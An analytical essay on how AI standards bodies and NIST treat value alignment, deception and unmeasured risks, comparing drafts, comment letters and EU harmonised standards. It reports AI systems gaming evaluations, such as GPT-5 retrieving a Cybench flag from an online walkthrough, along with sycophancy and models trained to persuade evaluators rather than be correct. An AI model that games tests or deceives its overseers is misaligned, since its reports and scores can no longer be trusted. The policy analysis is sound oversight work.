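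The draft on nudging is the main exception. A nudge steers people towards a choice without removing the others, as when a shopping app preselects the faster delivery. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging* is meant to provide "guidelines and requirements" for responsible design, along with key indicators. It is the closest SC 42 has come to regulating manipulation, and its requirements must be verifiable. Germany's public consultation on the draft closed in September 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and a European committee is handling it in parallel. If the requirements survive, they will show that committees can agree on verifiable requirements for a contested behavioural property. They may still miss a good deal, because a company knows when it has built a nudge, but a chatbot can pick up manipulative habits in training that nobody designed.

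A draft amendment to SC 42's terminology standard covers value alignment, although its title mentions only generative AI. In it, ISO/IEC (2025) describe AI alignment as the endeavour to align a system's use and outcomes with "the values and expectations of humans and human-centric objectives". They call "safety alignment" a subset of AI alignment, so they treat alignment as the broader idea, while Khlaaf places it outside safety altogether. The drafters give numbered definitions to "token", "prompt" and "diffusion model", but explain alignment only in running text. They don't specify which humans they mean, and the passage sets no requirements.

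### Bias has metrics and still no pass mark

Bias is a useful comparison because researchers have many ways to measure it. If values were left out of requirements only because they lacked metrics, one would expect SC 42 to have set a required limit on bias. Instead, it has published a Technical Report on bias and a Technical Specification on treating "unwanted" bias, which leaves open who decides what bias is unwanted.

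Reasonable measures of bias conflict. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to choose borrowers from two groups of 100 applicants. In group A, 50 people would repay a loan, and in group B, 20 would. In both groups the system approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, so its error rates are equal. It approves 50 people in group A, of whom 40 repay, and 32 in group B, of whom 16 repay. So 80% of approved applicants repay in group A, but only 50% do in group B. Someone who thinks approved applicants should be equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to would call this system biased.

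The bank can't satisfy both ideas of fairness unless the groups repay at the same rate or the system makes almost no mistakes. A committee that wants a pass mark has to choose between them, and it can't settle that choice by measuring better.

### IEEE 7000 and what an auditor can conclude

One standard does deal with values directly. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes standards, published IEEE 7000 in 2021 as a process for addressing ethical concerns in system design. ISO and IEC adopted it in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. A different joint committee, for software and systems engineering, is responsible for it, so it isn't on SC 42's list. It applies to any system, with or without AI.

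A developer of a chatbot that helps people with business plans would go through the process roughly as follows:

1. **Explore the context.** The developer describes how the chatbot will work and whom it could affect, including people who never use it, such as an entrepreneur's family.
2. **Elicit and rank values.** Stakeholders consider the chatbot from several ethical viewpoints. They ask what benefits and harms it could cause, what it could do to people's character, and which duties it could breach. They also draw on ethical traditions of the place where people will use it. The developer groups the answers under core values, such as honesty, and ranks them.
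3. **Define requirements.** The developer turns each important value into "ethical value requirements" and then into requirements for the system. Honesty might become a rule that the chatbot names the most serious weakness in every plan, or that it gives up a correct answer in at most 5% of test cases.
4. **Design for the risks.** The developer works out what could prevent the chatbot from meeting these requirements, chooses countermeasures and checks whether they work.
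5. **Keep it transparent.** Throughout the project, the developer records the values and the decisions in a register, so that others can trace a feature back to the value behind it.

An auditor can verify much of this from the register, which shows whom the developer consulted, which values those people raised, how the developer ranked the values and which requirements resulted. If the stakeholders put honesty first and no requirement covers it, the auditor has found a fault. Once the developer has turned honesty into a limit of 5% on flipped answers, a tester can also check the chatbot itself.

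The auditor can't conclude that the chatbot is honest or that its values are good. Suppose two developers follow the process equally carefully. One consults small-business advisers, who want blunt criticism, and the other consults first-time entrepreneurs, who want encouragement. The first builds a chatbot that criticizes plans and the second builds one that praises them, and both can claim conformity. The auditor also has no standard for deciding whether the flipped-answer test measures what the stakeholders meant by honesty. The developer still has to solve that construct-validity problem in step 3.

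Still, IEEE 7000 is strong evidence against the claim that a standards body with a verifiability rule must keep values out of its standards. It makes values verifiable by requiring a record of how the developer chose and used them. Because each project identifies its own values, the world's standards bodies don't have to agree on particular ones. The drawback is that a value gets only as much protection as the people on one project give it. IEEE 7000 moves values into process requirements, and it goes further than most standards that do this because its process must produce requirements for the system.

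### Why something is missing

The texts show where SC 42 has put values but rarely explain why. Part 2 allows drafters to explain why they included a characteristic, but it doesn't require them to explain inclusions or omissions. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) publishes summaries of SC 42's meetings, but these list decisions without the arguments behind them.

In April 2022 SC 42 approved a preliminary item called "Best practice guidance for mitigating ethical and societal concerns". A year later it agreed to ballot what was apparently the same project under the title "Guidance on addressing societal concerns and ethical considerations". The new title omits "best practice" and replaces "mitigating" with "addressing". Perhaps nobody could show which practices were best, which would support the claim that requiring measurable metrics pushes value alignment out of the standards. Alternatively, countries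 may have disagreed about which practices were best, or an editor may have wanted a more modest title.

A standard may also be missing because no proposal for it got far enough to be rejected. A proposal needs a sponsor, a two-thirds majority of the participating members that vote and, in a committee as large as SC 42, experts from at least five of the countries that support it. ISO and IEC also tell drafters to take market conditions into account, and acknowledge a tension between what is technically feasible and what the market will pay for. A proposed limit on deception could fail at any of these points, even if a perfect test for deception existed.

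The committees have better evidence. Under Part 1, a committee must respond to every comment on a draft, and the secretariat circulates the comments and responses to the members. Those records would show whether anyone asked SC 42 for a requirement on deception or alignment, and whether the committee replied that nobody could verify it.

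## NIST's risk lists and their drafts

ISO circulates the comments on its drafts only to committee members, but NIST publishes its drafts, and several outside groups have published the changes they requested. NIST released the draft of its generative AI guide, the Generative AI Profile, on April 29, 2024. Comments closed on June 2, and NIST's editorial board approved the final text on July 25.

The profile applies NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 to systems that generate text, images and other content. President Biden called for it in an executive order in October 2023. It defines twelve risks and suggests actions under the framework's four functions: Govern (assign responsibility), Map (identify the risks in a given setting), Measure and Manage. The profile is voluntary, but proposed state legislation would give companies a legal defence if they had followed a recognised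 framework of this kind, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's summary, *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order*. That would give companies a good reason to work through NIST's list, but it would also make them less likely to look for risks beyond it.

### What NIST removed

The draft's definition of a risk called Human-AI Configuration included the phrase "misalignment or mis-specification of goals". MIRI wanted to split that category in two, with misalignment and deception in a new one. The table compares the draft, as Sheppard Mullin reproduces it, with MIRI's proposal and the final text.

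| Part of Human-AI Configuration | April draft | MIRI's proposal | July final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion to algorithms | Included | Keep | Included |
| Automation bias or over-reliance | Included | Keep | Included |
| Treating the system as human | Included | Keep, if "inappropriate" | Included, if done "inappropriately" |
| Emotional entanglement | Included | Keep | Included |
| "misalignment or mis-specification of goals and/or desired outcomes" | Included | Move to a new category | Removed |
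| "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems" | Included | Move to a new category | Removed |
| "abuse, misuse, and unsafe repurposing by humans" | Included | Not mentioned | Removed |

NIST's final definition matches the narrower category that MIRI proposed, almost down to the word "inappropriate". NIST seems to have accepted half of the proposal, removing misalignment and deception from the old category without creating the new one. It may also have been responding to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit. In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, the Centre's Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024) complained that the category combined things with different harms and remedies, such as people's aversion to automation and a model's capacity for deception.

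Lack of evidence can't explain why NIST removed misuse from this definition. NIST had plenty of evidence that people misuse AI, and the introduction to the final list still describes misuse as a source of many risks. Everything left in the definition happens to the human user, so a wish to tidy up the category would explain all three removals, but not why misalignment got no other place on the list.

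NIST may not have wanted a longer list. Murray and colleagues asked for six additions: job losses from automation, persuasion and deception, accidents, collective failure, loss of control, and election interference. The final list has twelve categories, as the draft did, and none of the six became a category, even though job losses and faked election videos are much easier to count than misalignment. NIST also had only 53 days between the close of comments and approval, and it seems to have cut parts of the draft in that time, since MIRI's letter refers to a fifteenth suggested action under Measure 1.1 and the final text has nine.

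The need for consensus is unlikely to explain the phrase's removal. An open working group advised NIST, but NIST staff wrote the text and could have kept the phrase over any commenter's objection.

### Where misalignment and deception survive

NIST kept some references to alignment in the final profile. In an appendix, it lists "misalignment between systems and users" among the risks that acceptable-use policies can reduce. It also suggests that organisations collect user feedback to detect shifts in "alignment with community and societal values", and use interpretability methods to "verify alignment with intended purpose". It says human moderators should work in line with the social and cultural norms of the place where people use the system. The profile doesn't define any of these values, intentions or norms.

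In these cases, NIST moved the property from the list of risks to the suggested actions, so a company that reads only the list will not learn that a system might pursue a goal nobody intended. The suggestion about societal values also relies on users to notice the problem, which works badly when the problem is flattery they enjoy.

NIST moved deception to another risk, confabulation. The draft defined confabulation as confidently stated false content, and the final definition adds that users "may be misled or deceived" by it. But NIST describes confabulation as a natural result of predicting likely text. A chatbot that invents a court case because the citation looks plausible is making an error, whereas MIRI was worried about systems that mislead people in pursuit of a goal. Checking citations will not reveal whether a system does that. NIST says that how far language models can deceive people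 is an emerging area of study, although its reference list includes a 2024 survey of examples of AI deception.

NIST evidently read MIRI's letter, because at least four of MIRI's suggested actions appear in the final text in nearly the same words. These four call for organisations to recheck a system's guardrails when they use it in novel circumstances, set up warnings for when it enters a new domain, verify that security measures still work, and make sure they can switch the system off. NIST left out MIRI's condition that the ability to switch it off must hold up "even in the face of strong incentives to the contrary".

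A fifth suggestion had a different meaning in the final text. MIRI asked for regular evaluation of a system's "ability to circumvent security and safety measures". In NIST's final text, organisations evaluate a system's "vulnerabilities to possible circumvention of safety measures". This reads as a test of whether somebody else can get around the safeguards, rather than whether the AI itself can, as MIRI proposed.

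NIST also passed over MIRI's proposals to test whether a system can manipulate its own evaluations and to run exercises in which the system acts as an adversary. These proposals have in common that they treat the AI itself as a possible opponent, not that they are harder to measure than the suggestions NIST accepted. Checking whether a model can cheat on a test is at least as measurable as checking whether guardrails suit "novel circumstances".

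### Evidence that a risk exists

NIST gives a single reason for all the risks it leaves out. The profile covers risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" and does not consider "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems" (GAI means generative AI). NIST doesn't say that misalignment is one of these speculative risks. It defers them without setting a date, saying that future revisions will add risks as empirical evidence indicates them.

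MIRI conceded in its letter that current systems lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment a serious danger, and that the risks "may seem speculative". A NIST editor could have taken these concessions as a reason to leave misalignment out.

As worded, the criterion requires only evidence that a risk exists, which one well-documented case can provide. It doesn't require a metric for how often or how badly the harm occurs, so environmental impacts could qualify without an agreed one. Sycophancy should have qualified too. MIRI cited research that had already found sycophancy in leading models, and also a 2022 experiment on an AI agent in a video game. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how researchers trained the agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

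NIST could reply that the agent was not a generative system, and that neither example showed serious harm. This reply has some merit, because NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, and seeing that a model flatters people doesn't establish either.

But NIST did not hold every risk to that standard. The list includes help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a risk whose description begins "In the future". NIST cites studies by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND in which language models gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" to people planning a biological attack. It also acknowledges that some of the capabilities it describes are beyond existing tools. NIST kept this risk on the list even though researchers had measured it and found it to be low.

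There is a good case for doing so, because a biological attack could kill so many people that even a small increase in its likelihood matters, and because models improve quickly. Both arguments apply equally to misalignment in powerful systems. One difference is that the executive order behind the profile had already named biosecurity as a concern. NIST seems to have applied its evidence criterion less strictly to a risk that the government had told it to worry about.

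Immediately before stating the criterion, NIST complains about the "generally immature state of the science of AI measurement and safety", which is the one hint in the text that measurement mattered. Its staff may have counted only measured effects as evidence. If so, the lack of a metric helped exclude misalignment indirectly, by making the evidence for it look weak. NIST's treatment of environmental impacts counts against this reading, and no published NIST statement settles the question.

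The scope of another NIST document from the same month also excluded misalignment. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, drafted *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) as guidance for the most capable models. The draft covers harm that people do with a model on purpose, so it leaves out a model that pursues the wrong goal without anyone misusing it, whether or not that failure can be measured.

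### What the framework says about unmeasured risks

The claim that requiring metrics pushes alignment out fits NIST's general framework badly, because the framework has rules for risks without metrics. They are in two of its subcategories:

- **Measure 1.1** tells organisations to choose metrics for the risks they have identified, beginning with the most significant. They should properly document the risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured".
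- **Measure 3.2** tells them to consider ways of tracking risks that are hard to assess with current techniques, or for which "metrics are not yet available".

Under these rules, a developer that suspects its chatbot of manipulating people but has no test for it should record the suspicion, explain why it can't measure the problem, and consider how to keep monitoring for it. An auditor could check the records for all of this. NIST also warns in the profile against relying too much on quantitative metrics and suggests that developers demonstrate each metric's construct validity before release.

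MIRI asked for a stronger rule, under which organisations that can't measure a risk would assess whether it is safe to continue at all, and would not "implicitly" assume the risk is small. In the final version, NIST says organisations should track all risks they can't measure quantitatively, give the reasons, and include them in "marginal risks". In AI policy, marginal risk usually means the danger a system adds to what people could already do without it, so unmeasured risks go into the total, which is part of what MIRI asked for. But a reader who takes "marginal" to mean "small" will make the assumption MIRI wanted to prevent. NIST did not adopt the request to assess whether it is safe to continue.

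The rules have other weaknesses. Measure 1.1 applies to risks that an organisation has already mapped, and many organisations will start from NIST's list. If a risk is missing from that list, an organisation may never have to record that it is unmeasured. Measure 3.2 asks organisations only to consider tracking. The profile suggests one action under it, setting up a process to identify emerging risks with outside help, compared with nine for security under Measure 2.7.

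Starting with the most significant risks also makes it easy to neglect the others. In a comment on the framework's second draft, researchers at UC Berkeley argued that organisations should choose how to deal with every risk they identify, including those they consider less significant. Unmeasured risks are even easier to neglect, because an organisation that ranks its risks by score has no score for them.

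NIST tells companies to keep track of what they can't measure, but the framework is voluntary and nobody inspects the records, so it is unclear whether they do.

### Readiness for a standard

NIST sorted possible subjects for formal standards by yet another criterion, how far the science has come. It did so in its draft *Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (AI 100-5), one of the four drafts on which NIST (2024) requested comments that spring. According to Sheppard Mullin, the plan covers methods for showing where digital content came from and shared practices for testing AI systems. It puts human-AI interaction among the subjects that need significant foundational work first. Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks* notes that NIST asked in particular for comments on how to prioritise the subjects.

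NIST told companies in the profile to manage the risks of human-AI configuration now, but it judged in the plan that human-AI interaction was not ready for a standard. These positions are compatible because guidance can be looser than a standard. A readiness criterion can therefore keep a property out of standards while leaving it in guidance, much as ISO's verifiability rule does.

A subject may be unready for a standard because researchers lack a test for it or because they use the same word for different things. MIRI's proposed definition of misalignment, for example, covers any system whose objectives or behaviour don't fit "human values, intentions, or expectations". These can conflict, as when a developer wants its chatbot to flatter people.

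Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, might one day show what goal a system has, which tests of behaviour can't establish. NIST already suggests using it in the profile, but the government mainly treats it as a research topic. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* lists it among the research priorities in the government's 2025 plan. An auditor who had to "verify alignment with intended purpose" using today's methods would probably end up checking that the developer had tried to align the system.

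### Subjects that the White House wanted removed

In 2025 the Trump administration supplied a clear case of exclusion by politics. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that NIST revise its risk framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The stated aims were to protect free speech and to ensure that the AI systems the government buys reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". (The plan also called for a rule that federal agencies buy only from developers whose models are free of ideological bias.)

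None of this is a complaint about measurement, and NIST had more numbers for these subjects than for misalignment. The profile cites an estimate that training one language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights between San Francisco and New York. It also names several standard metrics for comparing how a system treats different groups. Better data would not have protected either subject, just as it would not have saved the ergonomics rule.

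The recommendation can't explain why NIST removed misalignment from the definition, because the removal came a year earlier, under a different president. It also changed the profile slowly, if at all. An online guide to the document, *NIST AI 600-1*, reported in early 2026 that the July 2024 version was still current.

The same plan asked NIST to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, soon tested them for a property that is plainly about values. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI had published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek by the beginning of October 2025. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the researchers asked the models 190 open-ended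 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and checked the answers for censorship and "narrative alignment".

This measures alignment, though narrowly. The researchers only had to check whether an answer matched a known political line, without deciding which values were right. Still, it shows that a value-laden property can get a metric within months when a government wants one. Other values may therefore lack metrics partly because there is too little demand for them.

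### Later evidence from NIST's own tests

CAISI has also studied behaviour that fits the phrase NIST deleted. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman on CAISI's research blog, discusses AI agents that pass tests in ways the testers didn't intend. One test, Cybench, has 40 hacking puzzles. To solve one, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5 found a walkthrough of the puzzle online, searched it for text in the flag's format and submitted what it found.

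The testers wanted to know whether the model could hack, but the scoring rewarded any model that produced the flag. This is mis-specification of a goal. NIST counted three solutions of this kind by GPT-5, one by o3, another OpenAI model, and none by the other models it tested, which included several from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The counts are not rates, because some models had more attempts than others, and four cases are too few to support a ranking. But NIST had asked for empirical evidence about generative systems, and these cases are evidence of that kind that it gathered itself.

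The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment that shows the harm more clearly. Researchers trained AI systems with feedback on their answers, and the systems became better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but not better at getting them right. There is now a fairly strong case for adding goal mis-specification to the list under the criterion in NIST's 2024 profile, and lack of evidence would be a poor reason to leave it out of a revised list.

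CAISI's other recent work concentrates on capabilities and security. Daily Security Review reports that in CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, agents built on the company's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI thus measured a behavioural property, but as a security issue. On May 5, 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* says the agreements cover frontier capabilities and AI security, and that developers may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testing such models is ideal for finding out what a system can do, but gives much less information about how the released version tends to behave.

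NIST's guidance has moved more slowly than its testing. *NIST AI 600-1* mentions a February 2026 CAISI initiative on AI agents but gives no date for a version of the profile that covers agents. It also mentions a March 2026 NIST report on gaps in monitoring AI systems after release, which found the largest gap in human factors. NIST had said in its standards plan two years earlier that roughly the same subject needed foundational work.

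### The White House accord

The next American document to test the claim will probably come from outside NIST. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

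Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and have set dates in January 2027 for minimum standards on internal controls and for reviews by their boards.

In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, these are management rules. An auditor of internal controls checks whether a company has sensible procedures and follows them, so the standards can cover a property that has no metric. They could, for example, require a developer to investigate every case in which a model misled its testers and to report the findings to the board. The auditor could check this from the test logs and board minutes, without a score for deception. If the January standards don't mention deception or misalignment, the companies' own interests will be a more plausible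 explanation than the lack of a metric.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will do the audits. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule that required accreditation, but the question is fair. American meat inspectors had legal powers and still couldn't tell a good safety plan from a bad one. An auditor who doesn't understand how a model might deceive its testers will tend to check whatever is easiest to count, even if the standard contains no numbers.

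According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to make the voluntary accord legally binding. If it does, companies would face penalties for failing an audit and have a much stronger reason to insist on requirements that an auditor can check without using judgment.

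## European standards for the AI Act

The European Union passed the AI Act first and then asked standards bodies to turn it into checkable requirements. The Act, in force since August 2024, protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so the people drafting the standards can't exclude values from the meaning of safety, as Khlaaf would. They have to say what a company must do to show that its AI system respects people's rights, in terms an assessor can verify.

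### From the Act to the presumption of conformity

The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. As Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, a system is high-risk if its use is on a list that covers fields such as education and law enforcement, or if it belongs to a product, such as an MRI scanner, that already needs an outside safety assessment. The path from a legal duty to a standard has five steps:

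1. The Act sets "essential requirements" for these systems in Articles 9 to 15. They cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 adds a quality management system for the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market.
2. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, for standards that give the technical detail.
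3. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Anyone can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry, and the national standards bodies normally hold a final vote.
4. The Commission reviews the standard and, if it approves, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. The law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements that the standard covers.

This presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) write in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that without it, every provider would have to devise its own proof of compliance and defend it line by line. The legal duty applies whether or not a company uses the standard.

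Each harmonised standard also has an Annex Z, which matches its clauses to the Act and must list the relevant requirements the standard leaves out. A property that JTC 21 omits is therefore still in the law, and the company has to prove compliance with it some other way. By contrast, there may be no law covering a property missing from an ISO standard.

General-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, are outside this programme. According to Marcelin's *AI Act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the Commission had not requested any standards for them by October 2026 and was referring companies to a code of practice. So JTC 21's harmonised standards will not cover the flattering chatbot unless somebody builds it into a high-risk system, such as one that grades students. The chatbot is left out because nobody has asked the committee to cover it, not because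 of metrics.

### One request with two numbers

The Commission has made two standardisation requests, so some sources cite M/593 and others M/613. It issued M/593 in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and M/613 in June 2025 to match the final text. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (European Commission, 2025) repeals the earlier decision, so M/613 is the current request, although CEN and CENELEC (2025) call it an amendment. It covers the same ten subjects and gave the committee ten weeks to finish the standards.

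The Commission wants the standards to include "objectively verifiable criteria", the same phrase that ISO uses to define a requirement. It qualifies this with "where applicable" and accepts specifications based on technology, process or method, so the standards do not need a number for every property.

The request also requires the standards to take account of the state of the art, a condition that may exclude more. The Commission defines the state of the art as what practitioners accept as good practice, which need not include research "still in an experimental stage". A committee that applies this definition could reject a new test for deception as too new, even if the test produced a clear and valid score.

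The Commission asks for standards that help eliminate or minimise risks to fundamental rights arising from a system's design and development. CEN and CENELEC must bring in experts on rights and report how they kept the standards in line with rights law. The Commission does not specify how much risk to a right is acceptable.

In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission describes the checklist it uses to review standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials, some from the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, applied the checklist to every draft. A good standard, by these criteria:

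- leaves no room for arbitrary choices
- contains reproducible tests that show compliance in an objectively verifiable way
- avoids interpreting the law or repeating it unsuitably
- sets requirements for the product, and not for the company's competence or resources

These criteria are hard to satisfy together when the subject is a value. A clause saying that a hiring system must not discriminate repeats the law and leaves much room for arbitrary choices. Anyone can check a clause saying that error rates for men and women may differ by at most two percentage points, but a drafter who writes it is arguably interpreting discrimination law. The drafter can avoid both problems by requiring the company to choose a measure of discrimination, justify it and record the results. The checklist thus pushes drafters towards process requirements for values, partly because clauses must be verifiable and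 partly because legal interpretation is left to others.

The officials who reviewed the drafts found problems mainly with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

A standard needs more than verifiability to be accepted. ISO/IEC 42001 was already available, but the Commission ruled that it could not support Article 17 because the two differ fundamentally on what "risk" means and what the management system is for. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A hiring system that wrongly rejects applicants creates a risk under the Act even if it never costs the company anything. Before that ruling, JTC 21 had also declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, as ETUC's *AI standardisation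 Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports.

### The drafts one by one

JTC 21 has published 18 documents and is working on 35 more, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. By late October 2026, only one of the documents the Commission requested had become a harmonised standard. CEN and CENELEC keep working drafts confidential, so for most of the others the only public evidence is their titles, the Commission's request and the articles of the Act they support.

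| Document | Subject | Status, autumn 2026 | Likely place of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published and cited | Procedures that the company runs |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development | Risks to rights that the company identifies and judges |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | In development | Information and controls for the people in charge |
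| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | In development | Metrics and levels that the company chooses |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development | Measures and requirements for managing bias |
| EN 18274 | Professional AI ethicists | Published | Competence of the ethicist |

**Quality management.** The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on October 19, 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard supports Article 17, which requires written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and the reporting of serious incidents. This moves values into company procedures, because a company needs a procedure for managing risks to rights, and an assessor can check that it exists and that staff follow it.

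**Risk management.** Article 9 requires a provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The provider defines these metrics, which are required for testing but not for listing a risk. The developer of a system that ranks university applicants could therefore list "treats applicants as less than individuals" as a risk without having any way to score it. That risk may then get less attention than the ones with thresholds, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

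An earlier list from Portail Qualité gives the title of the draft standard on bias as "Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems". If the final version keeps the requirements, JTC 21 will have gone further than ISO and IEC's committee. But a requirement to manage bias is weaker than a limit on it, and setting a limit would again require choosing between conflicting measures of fairness. The list places the draft under data governance, which suits bias from unrepresentative data. It is less suited to bias from the choice of goal, as when a hospital's system predicts patients' future costs instead of their medical needs.

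EN 18274 sets competence requirements for professional AI ethicists and leaves the ethical judgment to them. The Commission didn't request the standard, and it would fit badly with a checklist for product requirements.

The draft on AI-enhanced nudging also falls outside the ten subjects on which the Commission requested standards. Even if its requirements were good and verifiable, it would carry no presumption of conformity unless the Commission requested and cited it.

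### Accuracy as a test case

Accuracy is a useful test of the claim because it has many metrics. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". If missing metrics were the main obstacle, one would expect a European standard to specify what level of accuracy is sufficient.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think it won't. They begin with a skin cancer app said to detect melanoma with 99.8% accuracy, and point out that an app that always answers "no melanoma" could score about as well because the disease is so rare. The invented figures below show the problem for 100,000 people, of whom 200 have melanoma.

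| App | Melanomas found | Healthy people flagged | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Flags rarely | 120 | 100 | 99.8% |
| Flags readily | 180 | 998 | 99.0% |

The worst app ties for first place, though most people would reject it. Choosing between the other two is harder. The app that flags more readily finds 60 more cancers but wrongly alarms 898 more healthy people, about 15 for each additional cancer. More precise measurement would not show whether this tradeoff is worthwhile, because that depends on how bad it is to miss a cancer compared with sending a healthy person for a biopsy.

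Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four such choices. A developer has to select metrics, balance them against each other, measure them on representative data, and set a threshold. Even the third, which looks purely technical, requires somebody to decide whom the data should represent. If few of the test photographs show dark skin, a good overall score is weak evidence of how well the app works for patients who have it.

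In its request, the Commission already assigns much of this to the provider. It defines accuracy broadly, as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy. The standard must require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their metrics and levels. The Commission also wants metrics and defined levels for particular kinds of system, but only "where justified".

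Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore expect the standard to support procedural compliance and leave the value choices to providers and, ultimately, to enforcement agencies. They expect this because European standards bodies usually avoid hard normative questions, AI systems have too many different uses, and experts don't agree on acceptable error rates. The standard is unfinished, so this is a forecast, but the wording of the request makes it plausible.

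The same draft also covers robustness, where measurement is a bigger part of the problem. Bisconti and Galisai note that a model can give different outputs to the same input, and that a small change in the data can sharply reduce its performance. Two laboratories could therefore run the same test on the same system and get different results. Bisconti and Galisai propose defining reproducibility as the stability of measured properties. Laboratories would repeat a test under controlled changes and report how much the results vary.

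This would make robustness measurable enough to check, but someone would still have to decide how much failure to accept, as is already the case for accuracy. Bisconti and Galisai want general standards to define families of tests and sector-specific standards to set the limits. They argue that a rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool for medical diagnosis.

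### Who writes the standards

If the standards leave value choices to companies, it may be because companies write them. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large firms dominate AI standard-setting.

The Commission replied that it holds no official statistics on JTC 21's members. It cited a questionnaire, launched in March 2025 by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because the combined figure doesn't show how many experts represent civil society alone, and independent experts may also advise companies. It also doesn't show which experts write the text and which only attend.

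Outsiders can't easily check the figure. The membership list shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and participants agree not to reveal who said what in meetings without consent.

Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental coalition ECOS mostly observes. Groups concerned with children's rights and equality, such as 5Rights and Equinet, also take part. In a reply to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) said that experts on fundamental rights were far more active in the AI standards than in other product safety standards.

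Taking part is expensive, however. EU operating grants average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, which must cover all their standards work, not only AI. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations struggle with the length of the process, its cost and a lack of specialist skills.

It also defends a central role for industry, because drafting needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow the conflict-of-interest rules that govern the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission answered that those rules would exclude anyone who provides AI systems. This is a good reason not to adopt the rules in full, but it doesn't justify keeping employers' names secret.

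Time pressure may have narrowed participation further. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC gave the six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts who were already active. They also decided that a draft with a positive result at public enquiry can skip the final vote, in which case the committee will address comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. If a consumer group asks for a limit on error rates during the enquiry, the standard could be published and companies could be relying on it before the committee responds.

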